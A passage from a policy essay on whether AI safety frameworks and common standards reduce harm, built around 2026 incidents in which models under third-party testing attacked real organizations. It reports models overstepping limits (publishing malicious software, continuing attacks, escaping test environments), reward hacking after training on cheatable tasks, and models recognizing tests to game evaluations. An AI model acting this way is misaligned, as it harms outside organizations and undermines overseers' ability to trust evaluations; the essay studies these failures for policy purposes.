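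In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site while reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Google's models stopped on their own when they detected that they had reached real companies, according to Sabin, and an internal Anthropic research model also stopped on its own. But when Anthropic reran that model's test from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. Stopping once is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliably cautious.

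In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations. A better configuration check would not have prevented this, because the access was intentional.

### Could existing methods have prevented the incidents?

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a meeting in May, before the companies disclosed these incidents. It argues that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods", and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use those methods. Ball argued much the same about accounting standards.

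The configuration and oversight failures fit this view. Anthropic said that it or Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before testing, watched the logs in real time and reviewed more transcripts afterwards. None of these measures required new science. The models' conduct fits the view less well. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and its checks before release had not shown that the problem was so severe.

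The incidents also provide evidence for and against harmonization. They support it because developers and their testing partners needed one clear set of rules for isolating a test. Anthropic now asks partners to use closed networks by default, verify them before each evaluation, tell the model which targets are allowed, and stop any run that goes beyond them. If every developer wrote different rules, a firm such as Irregular would have to follow several sets and could easily mix them up.

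The case against harmonization is that relying on one testing firm spread the same weakness across developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organizations while being tested by Irregular. Google's case followed in September. This illustrates the danger that shared methods fail for everyone at once. But sharing a tester also meant that Irregular could notify the affected developers together and correct the problem for all of them.

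### What the incidents reveal about frameworks

The incidents show that a developer can have a safety framework and still lack basic protections in an important part of its work. The frameworks might still have prevented other failures, so the incidents don't show that they were useless. Nobody knows how many incidents the same companies would have had without them.

The incidents also don't show whether Anthropic's newer, looser policy contributed to the problem, because there were only four. One happened before Anthropic replaced its policy in February, and three happened after.

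Disclosure helped because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which allowed Anthropic to warn organizations that didn't know they had been hacked. Google publicly confirmed its incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, although Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. If customers and regulators judge developers only by their number of known incidents, developers will have a reason to search for incidents less and disclose fewer of them.

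Outside reviewers have also gained access since the summer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR using that report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. This should make later reviews more informative, but it came after the incidents and from an agreement with one evaluator, so it isn't evidence that a common framework works.

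### Decisions that frameworks may have changed

The evidence that frameworks have affected decisions is better than the evidence that they have reduced harm. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold in their framework. They added safeguards as a precaution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues link these decisions to the frameworks' "if-then" commitments, which specify what a developer must do if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

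Meta may have done something similar with Muse Spark. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, a machine-written summary of Meta's own report, says the company found elevated chemical and biological risks and added safeguards before release. OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra is a clearer case because it was expensive.

In each case, the framework called for roughly what the developer did. But a developer worried about biological weapons might have added the same safeguards without a written policy. Nobody has shown how many attacks the safeguards prevented, if any.

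Anthropic has also made costly safety decisions that it didn't attribute to its framework. In February 2026, it discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April, it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating. A study that credited every such decision to a framework would overstate the effect of frameworks.

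The company then tested whether removing bad tasks makes a difference. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating and compared it with the same model before this training. In simulations, the trained model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The original model did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that removing such tasks can affect a model's behaviour, at least in simulations. A framework that required developers to remove them could therefore reduce harm if it led more developers to do so.

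Newer models also did better when Anthropic recreated its most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet than the figures suggest, but relying on that would be unwise. Anthropic thinks changes to training may explain some of the improvement, and it does not credit a common framework.

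### A study that could measure the effect

Accounting researchers could at least partly separate the effects of standards from those of enforcement because countries changed the two at different times. AI researchers could use the same approach if some developers came under a common framework before enforcement began. This has happened in the EU, where duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them.

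The study would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on developers' own reports, such as the share of known failures that a developer's next model repeats. An outside laboratory would test each model, tell the developer what went wrong, and test the next model for the same problems. For example, if a model attacked a system outside its assignment, the laboratory would test the next model in a new situation with the same incentive to do so.

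Suppose three groups of developers start with their own frameworks. The first group must adopt a common framework in 2028 and gets inspectors in 2029. The second keeps its own frameworks and also gets inspectors in 2029. The third keeps its own frameworks and gets no inspectors. The table shows invented results.

| Share of known failures that recur | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework from 2028, inspectors from 2029 | 50% | 44% | 30% |
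| Own frameworks, inspectors from 2029 | 52% | 48% | 37% |
| Own frameworks, no inspectors | 54% | 50% | 45% |

In 2028, repeat failures fall by 6 points under the common framework and by 4 points among developers with no inspectors. Difference-in-differences gives the estimated effect of the common framework:

(44 − 50) − (50 − 54) = −2 percentage points.

In 2029, inspectors arrive at developers that still use their own frameworks. The same calculation gives the effect of inspection without a common framework:

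(37 − 48) − (45 − 50) = −6 percentage points.

Where developers already use the common framework, the estimate for the inspectors' first year is larger:

(30 − 44) − (45 − 50) = −9 percentage points.

The additional 3 points could arise because inspectors achieve more when everyone uses the same framework. They could also be a delayed effect of the framework itself, because developers may need two years to change their methods. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a fourth group that adopts the common framework but has no inspectors.

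### What could go wrong with the study

The largest problem is the small number of developers. If each percentage in the table came from 200 independent failures, chance would typically move each difference-in-differences estimate by about 7 points, enough to hide a 2-point effect. About 10,000 failures in each cell would reduce that variation to 1 point. But failures from the same company aren't independent, since one change in its training could fix hundreds of them. With only five developers in each group, even a million tests would mostly add detail about the same fifteen companies.

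The law might also affect the comparison group. Developers usually sell one model in many countries, so a company that improves its model for Europe may release the improved version everywhere. Other developers may copy the improvements. If the law reduces repeat failures by 10 points among regulated developers and by 5 points elsewhere, the study's estimate would capture only half of the law's effect on regulated developers.

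A company could withhold its riskiest model from a country with strict rules, just as some companies seem to have left regulated stock exchanges to avoid IFRS. The average safety of the models still available there would then improve even if none of them became safer. Researchers should therefore keep testing withdrawn models wherever people can still use them.

Developers can also act before a law takes effect. If they fix their worst problems in 2027 because they know the common framework is coming, the study will not measure that improvement unless testing begins before those fixes.

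Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could reduce repeat failures by training its model to recognize the laboratory's style of test, which would improve the results without making users safer. Secret tests that change each year would help, but the laboratory would also have to run every new test on older models to tell whether the models had improved or the tests had become easier.

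The Commission's enforcement powers began within two weeks of the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. If European test results improve after that, the cause could be the Commission's new powers or developers' alarm at the incidents. A comparison group would separate the two only if the incidents had alarmed its members equally, and the EU rules covered several of the developers with the most to fear.

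Arbitrary timing, which Leuz recommended for financial rules, would remove some of these problems. An AI regulator with too few staff to inspect every company at once could draw lots to decide which to inspect first. Inspectors would still have to deal with urgent dangers immediately, and researchers would have to leave those cases out of the comparison.

The study would be easier to run on ordinary high-risk AI than on the most capable models. Many more companies make products such as hiring software, and wrongful rejections are common enough to measure. The EU's high-risk duties will also start in two stages. A laboratory that began testing in early 2027 would have almost a year of results before the first deadline that December. The findings could show whether a common rule makes companies fix harmful faults they already know about, but not whether a framework can prevent a catastrophe.
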